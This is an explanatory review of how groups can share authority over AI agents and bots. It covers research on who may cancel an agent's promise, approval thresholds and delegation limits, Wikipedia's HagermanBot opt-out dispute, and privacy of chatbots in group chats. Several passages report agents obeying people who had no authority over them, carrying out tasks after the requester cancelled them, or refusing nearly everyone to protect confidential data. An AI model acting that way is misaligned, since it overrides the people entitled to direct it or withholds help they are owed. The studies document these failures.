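Settings that restrict who can trigger an agent cannot resolve a disagreement between two people who are both allowed to trigger it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied this problem in simulated workplace chats. In a typical episode, Alice asks the shared agent to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the agent promises to do it. After some other conversation, someone tells the agent not to bother, and later the agenda becomes final. The researchers recorded whether the agent booked the room.

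They argue that only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the agent from its promise to Alice, regardless of rank. They call this authority "standing". A colleague Alice left in charge has standing over the booking, but her manager may not. If a colleague merely reports that Alice has cancelled, the agent should ask Alice.

The experiment combined 15 situations, which varied the speaker and the kind of message, with eight types of task, three wordings and a short or long delay. Each combination ran with and without a written policy on who could cancel, which gave 1,440 episodes. The researchers tested six models on these episodes and published results for the 1,080 they had not used to tune their method. The agent could always see each person's job title and manager.

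Without the policy, the larger models tended to obey whoever spoke. When a colleague without standing directly cancelled a promise, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent. Some of this was forgetting, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31 per cent of promises that nobody had cancelled. Smaller models more often made the opposite mistake of carrying out a task after the person who had asked for it cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B did this in 69 per cent of runs when the cancellation was direct. It would acknowledge the cancellation and then book the room a few turns later.

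When the requester cancelled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead after all, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction in 67 to 100 per cent of runs. The sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 8 per cent.

The one-paragraph written policy raised the share of fully correct responses from 35 to 63 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50 to 81 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. With the policy, GPT-6.1 Sol consulted the requester in 98 per cent of cases where someone without standing had spoken, and never did so unnecessarily when the requester had cancelled the task directly. But the policy did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled tasks, and it raised GPT-6 Luna's rate of that error from 21 to 49 per cent.

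GPT-6 Luna's share of correct responses rose from 49 per cent with the policy alone to 83 per cent when it also kept a running list of its promises and their status. An agent needs information about both who may cancel a promise and whether that person has already done so. Tracking cancellations is more a record-keeping problem than a political one, and a group could reasonably leave it to ordinary software.

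Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on a wider range of problems, using simulated users. In one task, users with different levels of authority made requests that sometimes conflicted. For example, a chief executive ordered a halt to a project that an engineer wanted to continue. Conflict reduced accuracy for nearly all the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out instructions correctly 86 per cent of the time when they were compatible and 62 per cent when they conflicted. The drop was smaller for some stronger models, such as GLM-5.3, which went from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent.

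Another task put the model in charge of confidential information that only certain people were allowed to see. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping it from everyone else, but only 60.4 for helping the people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher for helpfulness, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. An agent that refuses nearly everyone can score well on privacy and still be of little use to the group.

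The researchers also had four models arrange meetings, dealing either with every participant or with one organiser who had everyone's calendar. The participants and their constraints were the same in both cases. Success rates were 15 to 32 points higher with a single organiser. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of several people and what each had said.

Both studies used scripted or simulated people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a live exploratory test on Discord, where twenty researchers interacted with OpenClaw agents for two weeks. They found that some agents complied with people who were not their owners.

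### Four ways to combine authority

If several people have authority over an agent, the group needs a rule for combining their decisions. It can require at least *k* approvals from *n* members, such as three out of five. The threshold can range from 1, where any one member's approval is enough, to *n*, where every member must approve. The group can also assign decisions by role, so that the treasurer approves payments and the secretary approves bookings.

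Several technical proposals from 2026 build these rules into software. In *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules while an agent runs, Besanson (2026) recommends requiring approval from everyone with relevant authority unless the designer explicitly chooses otherwise. A purchase might need approval from the requester, their manager and the finance department. For emergencies, the designer might instead let any senior doctor authorise an exception, but must state who qualifies. Besanson argues that software that accepts any one approval by default will sometimes act before it has all the approvals it needs.

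*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) includes approval by a set number of people as one of six types of delegation. A separate trusted check outside the core model counts the approvals before the system records that the agent has authority.

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) applies the role-based approach to a related problem, in which several people each have their own agent working on a shared task. Two engineers' agents might try to edit the same file, or three relatives' agents might plan one holiday. Each agent announces what it plans to do, and the system checks for overlaps. At first, only the owners involved or a designated arbiter may resolve a conflict. If someone escalates it, the decision passes to the person named in the escalation or to an arbiter.

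A group also has to decide what a bot should do when nobody makes a decision in time. In MPAC, if a conflict isn't resolved in time, the system blocks further changes to the disputed part. SARC cancels an action if the person who should rule on it doesn't answer before a deadline. Stopping by default is sensible for spending money or deleting files, but less so when doing nothing is itself harmful, as when an agent needs permission to take down a leaked password.

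The published tests provide little evidence about which rule a group should choose. Besanson ran 50 simulations of a purchasing task to compare SARC with other ways of enforcing restrictions, but did not compare unanimous approval with approval by one person. Ibrahim and Li gave mathematical proofs and measured how much computing time their system added. Qian and colleagues ran seven live demonstrations, including one in which an arbiter settled a dispute. In a code review with three agents, their system took about 27 seconds in total, compared with about 132 seconds when a person coordinated the agents one at a time. These engineering results are useful, but a system can be fast and still give authority to the wrong person.

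### An illustration: five members and one bank account

Requiring fewer approvals lets more sound requests through, but also more harmful ones. Suppose five members of a club share an agent that can spend the club's money. Each member approves a sound request within a day with probability 0.8 and a harmful one with probability 0.05. If they decide independently, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least *k* approve. For instance, the chance that at least one approves a harmful request is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 0.226.

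| Approvals needed | Sound request passes | Harmful request passes | Harmful request passes, with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.9997 | 0.226 | 0.089 |
| Three of five | 0.942 | 0.0012 | 0.040 |
| All five | 0.328 | 0.0000003 | 0.040 |

Requiring three of five members to approve looks like the best compromise. Compared with letting any one member approve, it blocks about 6 per cent more of the sound requests and about 22 per cent more of the harmful ones. With these numbers, the any-one rule is better only if the total value of the sound requests is more than about 3.9 times the total damage the harmful ones would do. For example, if the club gets 100 sound requests worth £10 each for every harmful one, the any-one rule is slightly better when the harmful request would cost £200, but three of five is better when it would cost £500.

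Requiring all five approvals is very safe but blocks two-thirds of sound requests on the first day. Many of these requests may only be delayed, although waiting does not help if a member objects. If members fail to approve only because they have not seen the request, and each has an independent 0.8 chance of approving it each day, all five will have approved it within three days with probability 0.96.

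It is too optimistic to assume that members decide independently, particularly on harmful requests, because they read the same message, trust the same treasurer and can see who has already approved. In the last column of the table, each member's overall chance of approving a harmful request is still 0.05, but their decisions are correlated. In 4 per cent of cases, the request is so convincing that all five members approve it. In the rest, each member approves independently with a probability of about 0.01.

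When members make the same mistakes, a harmful request gets past the three-of-five rule about 35 times as often as in the simple calculation, and requiring all five approvals makes almost no further difference. The club would gain more from asking one member to check the invoice with the supplier than from collecting two more approvals based on the same message.

### When an agent passes work to another agent

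An agent with valid approval may hand part of the job to another agent. The club's agent might ask a shopping agent to buy books, for example. Besanson proposes that authority can shrink along such a chain but never grow. If *A*₀ is what the members have authorised and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the limits on each agent in turn, the last agent may do only what lies in all of them: *A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₖ.

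Suppose the members have authorised purchases of up to £500, the club's agent has a limit of £200, and the shopping agent may buy only books. The shopping agent can spend up to £200 on books. It can't buy chairs, even though the club's agent could. If no action satisfies every limit, the work stops.

When one agent hands a task to another, the restrictions on the task have to be passed on too. Otherwise the club's agent, which must not buy alcohol, could ask an agent with no such restriction to buy it. Some restrictions are hard to pass on because the second agent lacks the information to apply them. If the club forbids spending when its balance is below £300 and the shopping agent cannot see the balance, the check has to happen before the handover. Besanson's rule is to make each check at the last point before the action where the necessary information is available.

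Ibrahim and Li add limits on how long authority lasts and how many times it can be passed on. A member could give an agent authority for one hour and let it pass that authority on once or not at all. In their model, every agent's access to a file must trace back to a person who is allowed to open that file. When the hour ends, the agent loses access, and so does any agent that relied on the same grant.

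These limits would prevent an agent from gaining powers through a chain of helpers, but they don't ensure that the original order was a good one. If the treasurer mistakenly authorises a £200 payment to a fraudster, the group will lose the money even if every agent in the chain stays within its limits.

### Settled rules, roles or everyone's wishes

The experiments and proposals do not resolve the disagreement about what should ultimately guide a group's agent. It could follow the group's settled rules, as Wikipedia's bots are supposed to do. It could also obey whoever has the relevant role, or try to do what would best satisfy the members as a whole.

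People can read settled rules before anything goes wrong and argue about them afterwards. A member who loses an argument can at least see that the same rule would have applied to anyone else. The improvement that Wei and colleagues got from one paragraph of policy suggests that capable models can use such rules. However, Yang and colleagues got mixed results when they gave four models a list of people's roles and authority with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for one model and fell by 5.8 for another, and the changes for the other two could have been chance. A group should therefore test its rules on the model it uses.

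A club's rules also won't cover every request, and a rule that a few active members wrote years ago may not reflect what people want now. When the rules don't cover a request, a sensible default is for the agent to ask before doing anything hard to undo. Too many questions would make the agent a nuisance, but GPT-6.1 Sol's results suggest that a model can learn when to ask from a short policy.

Giving authority to roles is quicker, because one person can answer. It also leaves decisions to people who know the subject, such as a treasurer who knows what the club can afford. But the agent may treat a senior title as authority over everything. In the experiment on promises, GPT-6.1 Sol, when given no policy, dropped a promise after a manager's hint in 86 per cent of runs, compared with 22 per cent after a colleague's. Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior titles,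 and stated in the instructions that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. The researchers call the fixed hierarchy in their tests "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They think authority should come from explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions.

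It is also not always clear who owns an agent. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) found that teams generally treated the AI agents in a shared document as a common resource. But members of one team that described its agents as shared also wanted each agent's owner to have special rights, partly so that each writer could keep their own style. Another participant was happy to use shared agents but wanted a personal one as an alternative.

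The third approach, satisfying the members as a whole, is appealing because it counts people who hold no office. Yang and colleagues express the general problem as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of benefits, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ, where *U* is how much each person gains or loses and *w* is that person's weight. The formula doesn't specify who sets the weights or how the agent learns the gains and losses. The researchers fixed the weights and the gains and losses in advance for their tests, so their results don't show whether models can weigh a real group's preferences.

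Suppose the agent is deciding whether to publish a photograph of five members. Four would be slightly pleased, a gain of 1 each, and the fifth would be upset, a loss of 3. With equal weights the total is 1, so the agent publishes the photograph. If the fifth member claims a loss of 5 instead, the total is −1 and the photograph stays private. An agent that decides this way can override a member's strong objection, which gives that member a reason to exaggerate it. The formula can include limits that no total can override, such as a ban on publishing anyone's picture without consent. But someone has to decide on those limits, so the group still needs settled rules.

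Wikipedia's arrangement is the most convincing of the three for actions that could harm someone, and it already has much of what is good about roles. Its rules give specific powers to operators, administrators and users who direct a bot, and other editors can change those rules. Members' wishes matter most when the group writes the rules, perhaps by drafting the agent's instructions together. An agent can safely weigh preferences case by case when little is at stake, such as when choosing a meeting time.

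All three approaches give a say only to people the group recognises as members. The guest in the club's chat has no vote, no role and no part in writing the rules. The guest's only protection from the agent may be an opt-out, if the operator provides one.

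## What say do people have who never asked for the bot?

Bystanders seldom help decide whether a bot may run, but they can sometimes opt out of its actions. On Wikipedia, opt-outs became a normal feature of bots after a December 2006 dispute over HagermanBot, which signed comments that people had left unsigned. Geiger's chapter in *Critical Point of View* traces the dispute through the editors' messages.

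### The HagermanBot dispute

In 2006 people commented on Wikipedia talk pages by editing them like articles, and the software did not add their names. They signed by typing four tildes, which the software replaced with a linked username and the time. If someone forgot, readers had to search the page's history to find out who wrote the comment. Wikipedia had a guideline that everyone should sign, and some volunteers added missing signatures. On 17 October an editor called ZeroOne spent twenty minutes doing this for eight comments. ZeroOne soon suggested a bot for the job, but the discussion ended without a decision after about a dozen comments.

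Another editor, Hagerman, wrote such a bot and applied for approval on 1 December. The only reviewer to take part was Tawker, whose AntiVandalBot had stood for election two weeks earlier. Tawker asked for a demonstration and a technical detail, then approved the bot about a day after Hagerman applied. HagermanBot started just after midnight on 3 December. It signed 790 comments on its first day and made more than 5,000 edits over the next five days. A person working at ZeroOne's pace would have needed about 33 hours to add the first day's signatures.

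Some early complaints were about bugs, which Hagerman fixed promptly. Others were about the bot's normal behaviour. It labelled a comment as unsigned almost immediately, so people who had forgotten to sign had no time to fix the mistake themselves, and one editor called the label "embarrassing". Hagerman accommodated people who did not want a bot editing messages that others had left for them, but people who did not want a bot to alter their own comments were harder to satisfy.

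One of them was an editor called Sensemaker, who signed comments with a dash and that name but left out the time. The bot did not recognise this as a signature. After it had labelled about a dozen comments, Sensemaker asked Hagerman how to make it stop. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to make an exemption and changed the code 15 minutes later. Then another editor, Fyslee, argued that an exemption would defeat the bot's purpose, because readers need to know when people made their comments. Hagerman changed the code back. Sensemaker complained in an unsigned comment, and the bot signed it.

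Sensemaker then asked the Bot Approvals Group to require an opt-out, objecting that Hagerman could "force something upon people who expressly ask to be excluded". The bot's supporters replied that it was only carrying out a guideline the community had already accepted. They said signatures and times made discussions easier to follow and check, and anyone who disliked the guideline could seek consensus to change it. The critics thought Hagerman should be the one to seek it, because a bot that enforced the guideline on everyone was new.

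Sensemaker accepted that the bot might be convenient for other people, but argued that they should not impose it on someone who had asked them not to, whether or not signatures were useful. Sensemaker would not have done that to them, and wanted "the same basic courtesy" in return.

The critics were right about the procedure. Editors had agreed that people should sign their comments, but one reviewer's approval was poor evidence that editors wanted a program to make everyone do it. The supporters had the better argument about the signatures themselves. Signatures mainly help other readers, so if each author can refuse one, the discussion becomes harder for everyone else to follow.

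### Why constant enforcement felt different

Volunteers had been adding missing signatures for some time without causing this kind of trouble. Geiger explains the difference with an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A police officer enforcing a speed limit can let an ambulance through, but a speed bump slows every vehicle. In the same way, a volunteer who saw "-Sensemaker" at the end of a comment would have known who wrote it and could have left the comment alone, but HagermanBot treated it like any other comment without a standard signature.

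Occasional enforcement had also hidden a disagreement among editors about whether everyone should sign their comments or whether signing was optional. Volunteers corrected only a fraction of unsigned comments, sometimes days or weeks late, so the two groups could work side by side without noticing that they disagreed. HagermanBot imposed the stricter interpretation on everyone. An objector could delete its label, but this took effort every time, while the next label took no effort from Hagerman.

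Part of the annoyance was about being corrected in public. In December 2014, an editor commenting on SineBot, a later bot that did the same job, asked to opt in to automatic signatures "without calling us out for not having signed the post" (*Signatures/Archive 11*, from Wikipedia's signature policy talk page). According to Wikipedia's signature policy, the site's reply tool now adds a signature when someone posts a comment. Readers still see who wrote the comment and when, and the writer doesn't get a notice about forgetting to sign.

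### From one list to a general tag

On 6 December an editor called Rich Farmbrough agreed with Hagerman about the guideline but suggested a public list of people whose comments the bot would not sign. Farmbrough argued that bots should be "better behaved than people", or editors would develop "botophobia". Hagerman accepted the suggestion the next day. The bot already had two tags that stopped it from signing particular text, but Hagerman had intended them for things like banners and had begged people not to use them to avoid signing comments.

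Others wanted the bot to sign only for people who had asked it to. One editor, Rory096, thought the bot was a great concept but didn't like it editing people's messages without their consent or even their knowledge. An opt-in would have protected everyone from the start, including people who had never heard of the bot. But it would also have made the bot much less useful, because newcomers who didn't know they should sign would probably not have added themselves to a list for automatic signatures.

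The opt-out list was very useful to Hagerman. Most messages about the bot were bug reports or thanks, but a small but growing number of people kept complaining after the settlement. In January 2007 one asked, "Who gave you the right to do this?" Hagerman linked to the approval and invited the person to opt out. The offer dealt with the immediate problem, but it also turned an objection to how the bot treated everyone into a request about one account. Geiger notes that the list could make angry editors lose interest in the debate altogether.

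About a week after Hagerman introduced the list, an editor called PockingtonDan launched PocKleanBot without approval. When someone flagged an article as needing cleanup, this "nag-bot" left messages for people who had edited the article. Other editors promptly had the bot banned, and many wanted it to contact only people who had opted in. PockingtonDan replied that the bot would be useless if it could not send unsolicited messages. Farmbrough again proposed an opt-out, this time one any bot could use.

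The result was a tag called "nobots", which people could put on a page to keep bots from editing it. The Bot Approvals Group would approve PocKleanBot only if it supported the tag. PockingtonDan withdrew the bot anyway, but the tag stayed in use. HagermanBot began supporting it on 18 December, fifteen days after its first edit. Two days later a committee member approved AzaBot, which left messages on people's talk pages, and asked its operator to support the tag as well. The operator published a 75-line function for this. Other developers cut it to four lines, translated it into several programming languages and later built it into the software that many operators used to write bots, which made supporting the tag easier than ignoring it.

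In 2007 several groups of editors started using bots to deliver newsletters to their members, some of whom considered them spam. Committee members began to ask for an opt-out, with instructions in every newsletter. The approval rules then formally required newsletter bots to respect people who did not want their messages. By May 2024, however, Wikipedia's bot policy only encouraged operators to offer an opt-out from non-critical messages, and it listed the general tag among its configuration tips.

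The tag also works only if developers cooperate. It can exclude all bots or only named ones, but it can't stop a bot whose developer hasn't included the check. *Template:Bots*, the tag's documentation on a sister wiki, says that bots "are not bound to observe" it, and that this depends on what they do, who owns them and the terms of their approval. On Wikipedia, the committee can make obeying the tag a condition of approval, at least for operators who apply.

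A more basic limit is that the tag applies only to the page it is on, while Hagerman's list covered a person's comments on any page. If Sensemaker had put the tag on a personal talk page, HagermanBot would have stayed off that page but kept signing Sensemaker's comments everywhere else. An AI agent that answers people across many pages would need something like Hagerman's list, because someone who wants to be left alone can't tag every page where they might write.

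### Newcomers and anti-vandalism tools

An opt-out can't do much for people whose edits look like vandalism, because vandals would use it to exempt themselves from anti-vandalism bots. But these bots also remove well-meant edits by newcomers.

The best-known evidence that this drove people away comes from *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012). The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in March 2007 and then fell. To check whether newcomers had become worse, the researchers and several Wikipedia volunteers rated the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share who were at least trying to help fell from 92.2 per cent in early 2005 to 79.8 per cent in early 2006 but then stayed fairly steady, so a fall in quality could not easily explain the decline that began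 in 2007.

Wikipedia's treatment of these good-faith newcomers changed. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent. Each percentage comes from a sample of roughly 80 people, so the number still editing fell from about 21 to about 9. That fall is unlikely to be pure chance, but its true size could be quite different.

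Among good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted, the share reverted with a tool rose from zero in 2006 to 40 per cent in 2010. In the researchers' statistical model, these newcomers were even less likely to stay than those reverted manually, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Going by the published standard error, the odds of staying could have been anywhere from 3 to 99 per cent lower after a tool revert than after a manual one. A larger sample of 100,000 newcomers gave a much more precise estimate, a reduction of about half, but it included vandals.

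Most tool-based reverts of newcomers' edits involved programs such as Huggle, which shows suspicious edits to a person who accepts or rejects them with a click. Halfaker and colleagues suggest that fully automatic bots played a smaller part because earlier controversies had taught their developers to be careful. *LLMs in Wikipedia* reports that vandal-fighting bots reduce newcomer retention, but this evidence doesn't support a claim specifically about bots.

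The tools also affected whether newcomers got a reply after a revert. When newcomers raised the matter on the article's talk page, people who had reverted them with Huggle replied only 7 per cent of the time. Users of Twinkle, a tool that works inside the normal page, replied 53 per cent of the time, and people who reverted manually replied 56 per cent of the time in 2010. The researchers also counted 2,250 attempts by 918 newcomers to start a discussion after a bot had reverted them, but none of the major bots could reply.

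These tools also did a lot of good. By 2012 ClueBot NG was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Without it, volunteers would have had to spend far more time on this work, and readers would have seen more vandalism.

Later research makes it less likely that tools were the main cause of Wikipedia's decline. Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) covers 769 large wikis hosted by the company Wikia. On average, these wikis also grew, levelled off and declined, and as they aged, newcomers had more of their edits reverted and were less likely to stay. The wikis had too few bots and editing tools for the researchers to measure any effect. Evidently something other than automation can produce this pattern, although tools may still have made it worse on Wikipedia.

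Checking newcomers' work doesn't have to discourage many of them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) examined 17 language editions of Wikipedia that held some edits for review before readers could see them. The system made newcomers less likely to return, but the effect was extremely small. Waiting for approval may be less discouraging than seeing an edit removed.

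*ORES* (2019), a paper on a machine-learning system for Wikipedia, reports that research on these problems made newcomers' experience a much more important political issue there. The damage has been hard to repair. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) tested a page that suggested suitable tasks to newcomers and found no evidence that it made them more productive.

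Contact with a person seems to help a little. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship*, studied 34,073 newcomers who had asked a volunteer mentor a question. About 22 per cent of those who got a reply edited an article in the next two weeks, compared with about 20 per cent of similar newcomers who did not, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points for questions about rules and norms, which a newcomer might well ask after a revert. This was not a randomised experiment, and the overall estimate roughly halved when the researchers measured both groups from the same moment. About a quarter of all questions got no reply.

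People who cannot opt out of a bot therefore need someone who will answer them. Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to give prompt and civil help as a condition of running any bot. An operator may also take questions by email or on a site such as GitHub, but these cannot replace a place to ask on a wiki. Email can reveal someone's identity, and GitHub requires another account, so a newcomer who has just had an edit removed may give up rather than create one.

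### Bots that read group chats

HagermanBot and ClueBot NG left visible edits, but a bot in a group chat can read messages for months without posting anything. *Bot Among Us* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 374 people about such bots in October 2024. About two-thirds answered about WhatsApp, and most of the others about Discord or Telegram.

Fewer than half of the survey's participants said they always or usually checked for bots when they joined a group, and about one in ten never did. Some thought they didn't need to check because bots were easy to notice, which is true only of bots that post or have a clear label. The survey cannot measure how many people are in a chat with a bot they have never noticed, because every participant had already seen or used one. The general public is probably less aware of bots than the participants were.

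Only 41.7 per cent of respondents correctly identified which messages a bot could read on their platform. Among those who got this wrong, WhatsApp and Discord users most often thought a bot received only the messages it needed for its job. Telegram users more often thought a bot could not keep messages that people later deleted. Deleting a message from a chat does not remove a copy the bot has already stored. People who felt well informed about bots were no more likely to know which messages bots could read.

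The researchers also asked what bots should be able to read. The most popular answer, chosen by 41.6 per cent, was only the messages a bot needs for its normal operation. Another 31.1 per cent would limit it to messages that mention the bot, and 14.5 per cent would let it read everything. People's second choice depended on the bot's job. They would let a bot that sends reminders read only messages that tag it, but would let one that helps moderators catch spam read all messages.

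When people learned what bots could access, the share who agreed that this raised privacy concerns went from 64.3 to 73.2 per cent, and 68.4 per cent said they would avoid controversial topics when a bot was present. These figures leave out Discord users, because the researchers had given them a misleading description of what Discord's bots could read. A bot could make a group's conversation more guarded just by being present, though people who say they will change their behaviour often carry on as before.

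The platforms differ in what they tell members about bots and in what they let bots read. Discord labels bots clearly. By default, its bots can read the content of a message only if it mentions them or contains one of their commands, and developers need Discord's approval to give them more access. Telegram has a similar default, which developers can turn off, and its member list shows whether a bot has access to messages. LINE, a messaging service, lets bots read everything and marks them with an unexplained shield icon. WhatsApp had no official support for bots in groups when the researchers examined it, so a bot there usually ran through an ordinary account and could look just like a person.

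Administrators on the other platforms, like those on Discord, could add a bot without asking members. One survey respondent said that anyone who wants to take part in public Discord-style communities "can't opt out of chatbots". Chou and colleagues accept that getting everyone's consent is rarely practical. They recommend that platforms notify all members when someone adds a bot, explain what it can access, and let people raise concerns or opt out of data collection.

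### When an opt-out is enough

An opt-out suited HagermanBot well. Its edits were easy to see and undo, and it did the same thing to the same people again and again, so someone who objected to the first signature could prevent later ones. The opt-out came too late to stop the first signature, but that signature did little harm.

An opt-out works only for people who know about it, so the operator can underestimate how many members object. Suppose 300 members of a 1,000-member chat server would object to a bot that reads everything. If 40 per cent of them understand what the bot reads, and half of those find the opt-out, only 60 people will use it. The operator may conclude that 6 per cent of members object when the true figure is 30 per cent. A low number of opt-outs is therefore weak evidence of consent, especially in a group with many newcomers.

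Opting out of a bot that reads messages may come too late. If someone mentions an illness in a chat and then discovers that an AI agent has read it, opting out can keep the agent from reading their next message, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done with the first one, such as putting it in a summary for somebody else. The operator could delete the stored copies, but would have to know which ones to delete. Telegram doesn't notify bots when people delete messages, so a developer can't make a bot automatically delete its copies of them.

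Some people affected by an agent are not in the chat. Chen and colleagues' review includes people who never use an assistant but whose information reaches it through someone else's account or through sensors in a shared space. If a club member pastes a friend's message into the group chat, the friend sees no notice and has no setting to change. An opt-out list would not help if the software checks only who posted each message, because the club member posted this one.

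Limiting what the agent reads and keeps protects these people better than leaving them to object afterward. An agent that answers questions can work from only the messages that mention it, and members who want it to read more can opt in for their own messages. There is a stronger case for letting a moderation bot read everything, since spammers will not mention it. Its operator should tell people before they post that the bot reads every message, delete messages once the bot has checked them, and give anyone whose message it removes a person to complain to.

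## What happens when a chatbot joins a group conversation?

A chatbot in a group has to determine when to speak and whom to address, whereas with one person it can simply reply to each message. Everyone in the group can also read its replies, so a remark to one member can embarrass that person in front of the rest. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how groups use computers together, therefore treat group chatbots as a separate design problem. They have tried one in a live community and tested others in experiments, mostly to see whether a bot could get quiet members to say more.

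### One-to-one and group chatbots

Seering, Luria and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Dyadic Interactions*, sorted chatbots into three kinds. A dyadic chatbot mainly talks with one person at a time, even if it holds thousands of such conversations at once. A broadcasting chatbot posts messages that many people see but doesn't join their conversation. A multiparty chatbot talks back and forth with several people together. A bot can be in a group chat without being multiparty. The researchers counted one Slack bot in their review as broadcasting because all it did was post offensive comments whenever somebody mentioned Donald Trump.

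Of the 104 research papers the researchers reviewed, 91 dealt with dyadic (one-to-one) chatbots, six with broadcasting ones and six with multiparty ones. They also collected 130 chatbots in current or recent use, of which 103 were dyadic and 13 multiparty. This second count is rougher, because the researchers chose examples to show variety and stopped when an hour's search turned up nothing meaningfully different.

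Bots were common in groups. *The Social Roles of Bots* (Seering, Flores and colleagues, 2018) found that on Twitch, a live-streaming service where viewers chat during a broadcast, bots communicated at a much higher rate than other types of users. But few bots could follow an open conversation among several people. People judge when to speak from cues such as status, body language and tone of voice, and they still interrupt one another. Designers usually avoided the problem by giving the bot strict rules about when to speak. A recent example is OpenClaw's default setting, under which an agent answers only when someone mentions it.

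Seering and colleagues also asked what it would take for members to accept a bot as a legitimate participant. One of their design ideas was LawmakerBot, which would make a new rule every morning and punish anyone who broke it. They thought a community would be unlikely to accept this from a newcomer, so the bot would first have to win members' trust. They never built LawmakerBot, so this is a conjecture, but it helps explain why formal approval did not settle the HagermanBot dispute.

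### A chatbot that a community adopted

*It Takes a Village* (Seering, Luria and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of BabyBot, a chatbot that researchers ran for three weeks in an established Twitch channel in June and July 2019. The channel had 20 to 30 regular members, who gathered to watch one streamer play games. The lead researcher got the streamer's consent early on and spent time learning the channel's norms. The bot ignored messages from viewers who joined an opt-out list.

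BabyBot was designed to resemble a child learning to talk, and it passed through baby, toddler, adolescent and teenage phases over ten streaming sessions. In the baby phase it made gurgling sounds and sometimes said it was hungry, and viewers could type a command to feed it. Later it wrote sentences using a Markov chain, a simple statistical method that picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a source text. Its only source text was the channel's chat. To avoid a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the public on Twitter and became notorious for offensive posts, the researchers relied mainly on choosing a community with good habits.

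Members came to treat the bot as theirs. About halfway through, they decided it was no longer a baby, discussed new names and chose PeteBot in a poll. They said hello and goodnight to it, and somebody gave it a subscription to the channel, which otherwise only regular members had. When it produced a violent phrase, several people told it off. One member had tried to teach it to like vodka and was delighted when the word appeared in one of its messages.

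Luria, Seering and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Chatbots as Community-Owned Agents*, credit three design choices. Members could shape the bot creatively, they felt personally responsible for how it turned out, and it sometimes said things that seemed meant for one person. For example, other members often teased one woman by calling her the channel's mother, and she was thrilled when the bot announced that she was "nobodys mom of any kind".

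These explanations are plausible, but the researchers inferred them afterward from a single success. They had no second channel with a bot that lacked one of the three features, so they can't show which one mattered. The streamer's support may have mattered more than any of the three features.

Luria and colleagues were interested in ownership because it affects whom a bot should answer to. If someone asks a household assistant for their partner's calendar, the right response depends on whether the assistant belongs to both of them equally or to the partner alone. Members of BabyBot's group acted as joint owners when they renamed it, but they could not make the change themselves. The researchers had to create a new Twitch account and connect the program to it.

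Members had less control over the bot's speech than they may have thought. The bot did not understand the words it used, so telling it not to hit things could not teach it that hitting was wrong. Because it built its sentences from the chat, the scolding could even have given it another example of the word "hit".

Members therefore controlled the bot only as far as the researchers chose to follow their wishes. That worked because the researchers wanted the community to shape it. Luria and colleagues warn that companies control the chatbots they provide and collect data from them, and that a chatbot's design could give people a false sense of ownership. Naming a bot is much easier than getting control of it, so a group that wants to know whether it owns its bot could ask who can change its instructions, see what it has stored and turn it off.

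### A bot that asks quiet members to speak

BabyBot's job was to be good company, but other researchers have built bots to act as facilitators, keeping a discussion on track and making sure everyone gets a say. In *Bot in the Bunch* (2020), Kim, Eun and colleagues built GroupfeedBot for the messaging service Telegram. It kept time and summarised people's opinions. It also asked members who had said nothing what they thought, and later asked whoever had written the fewest words to explain their view. It thanked silent members who answered within 90 seconds and told the others to answer later.

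The researchers first tried GroupfeedBot with 25 people in six small groups. Participants liked its timekeeping and summaries and called it a "manager" or "moderator". The researchers then compared two groups of ten strangers. One used GroupfeedBot and the other used a basic bot that gave instructions but didn't facilitate. Both groups estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, planned a day in Korea for a foreign friend, debated a moral dilemma, and looked for a tactful way to learn someone's name after forgetting it.

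People who used GroupfeedBot rated the discussion much fairer, at 5.16 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.91. Answer quality was almost the same, at 6.71 and 6.60 out of 10.

It is less clear whether they took part more evenly. Kim and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person in a large group does everything. Over the whole session, participation was more even in GroupfeedBot's group (0.225) than in the basic bot's group (0.296). But in the separate tasks, GroupfeedBot's group was more even only in the moral debate (0.268 compared with 0.380). It was less even in the other three, most clearly in the puzzle about the forgotten name (0.395 compared with 0.278). Participation can be uneven within tasks and still even out over a session if different people do most of the talking in each task. Each bot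 had only one group of ten, though, so one talkative person could have produced much of the difference.

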